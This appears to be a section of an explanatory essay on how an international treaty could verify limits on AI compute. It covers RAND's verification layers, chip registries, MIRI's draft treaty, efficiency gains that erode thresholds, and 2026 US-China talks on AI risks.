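The United States can impose conditions like these only while other countries need its technology. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that if Americans did not sell chips to China, the Chinese would make their own (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A treaty would have to cover Chinese chips too, and China would have to agree to the checks.

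### How could a treaty check the count?

The most detailed proposal comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It concerns activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The government under inspection declares what its large data centres have been doing, and the inspectors then make four checks:

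- The declared models and their outputs really came from the declared work.
- The models, data and code meet the rules.
- The declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

All four have to work, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government would build a hidden data centre.

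Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers", or ways of making these checks. Each layer would cover all four checks if it worked fully.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved software and keeps a record of its work | Unsolved technical problems; each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined reads the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
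| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the energy used with the work declared, and repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems; needs a separate computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
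| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the other, as it already does | Hard to prove to a third party |

Suppose a developer declares that its chips spent March training a certain model, and hands over copies of the model saved at different points in the run. Inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches on the trusted computer and check whether they get the same results. Sensors, in this case power meters, then show whether the declared work explains all the electricity the chips used. This check is limited by the meters' precision. If they were accurate only to within 5 percent, an operator with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which is the whole military share in the example. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small activities could go undetected within these margins of error.

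A chip registry would help mainly with hidden data centres. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and inspectors would compare the list with the chips they found in data centres. It would work best for new chips, because millions have already left the factory without such records. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, which is a partial step towards a registry.

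Limits on networks would weaken the assumption that a government can join all its chips. A 2024 RAND report examined a "fixed set" design, in which each chip can exchange data quickly only with a certain group of others. If the 100,000 chips were in sealed groups of 5,000, each group alone would need 19 months to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips could still serve ordinary customers. But developers are finding ways to train models over slower connections, which makes the limit less effective.

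None of this identifies military work as such. Baker and colleagues include a possible rule on large models specialised for military purposes, which inspectors might check by looking for weapons data in the training material. They note that small-scale AI, which is mostly outside their scheme, may often be enough for narrow military uses. A general-purpose model could also pass this test, because its developer may never have trained it on weapons data. Governments would have to let the trusted computer examine the data they most want to keep secret.

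### How ready are these methods?

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The hardware layers are not ready. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but they expect governments to be able to get around these layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their paper had not gone through formal peer review, and the designs still have to be built into devices and tested against attempts by both the American and Chinese intelligence services to break them.

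In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine how governments could verify five families of possible agreements. The University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, describes an ideal scheme as one that lets a country show a rival it is following the rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is hopeful that new tools can do this. The two reports agree on the general approach, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Miles Brundage worked on both.

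The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone further and drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, far below what developers already use, and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

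The draft does not need to distinguish civilian from military chips, because it aims to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. That makes the counting simpler but the treaty much harder to accept. The draft describes many of its thresholds as guesses that need further study, and suggests leaving such details out of the main text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of nuclear inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That would make the numbers easier to revise, but governments would be signing before they knew exactly what inspectors could see.

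### What would the count be worth?

Even an accurate count of chips would become less informative over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months (with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months). At the central rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched in two years with an eighth as much compute. The same 5,000 military chips could then train it in about ten weeks instead of 19 months.

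A treaty could lower its thresholds on a schedule, but the parties would have to predict progress or renegotiate often. The Californian draft would also restrict research into the better methods that make lower thresholds necessary, but research is harder to detect than a data centre, and some of it requires few chips.

Inspectors of AI developers could also take the technology with them, a risk that missile inspectors did not pose. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and an inspector who learned how a developer trains its models might gain an advantage worth years of work. The proposals try to prevent this by having sealed computers do the checking and report only whether the developer has complied. Both governments would have to trust those computers, which do not yet exist in a form they would accept.

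Equal compute would not give two countries equal capability. One might have better data, better engineers or more experience of using AI in its armed forces. SALT II's overall limit on missile launchers and bombers had the same weakness. But a missile launcher did much the same job in 1985 as in 1979, while a chip can become several times more useful within one treaty's lifetime.

### What the United States and China have discussed

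In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

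Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same summit he had opposed any form of "globalist" AI regulation (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

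These public accounts do not mention limits on chips, counts of data centres or inspections. The commitment on human involvement is a promise about use, like Brezhnev's promise on refuelling, but harder to check. A satellite might have photographed a Backfire beside a tanker, but it cannot show whether an officer studied a list of targets or simply approved what the software proposed. Bessent's account does not define "involved", so either practice might satisfy the commitment.

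The exchange on testing could be more useful for a future limit. American and Soviet officials never agreed on how to measure the Backfire's radius. If American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test a model, including which tools it may use and how much compute it gets, they could at least compare their results. They would still have to decide which models and chips to count.
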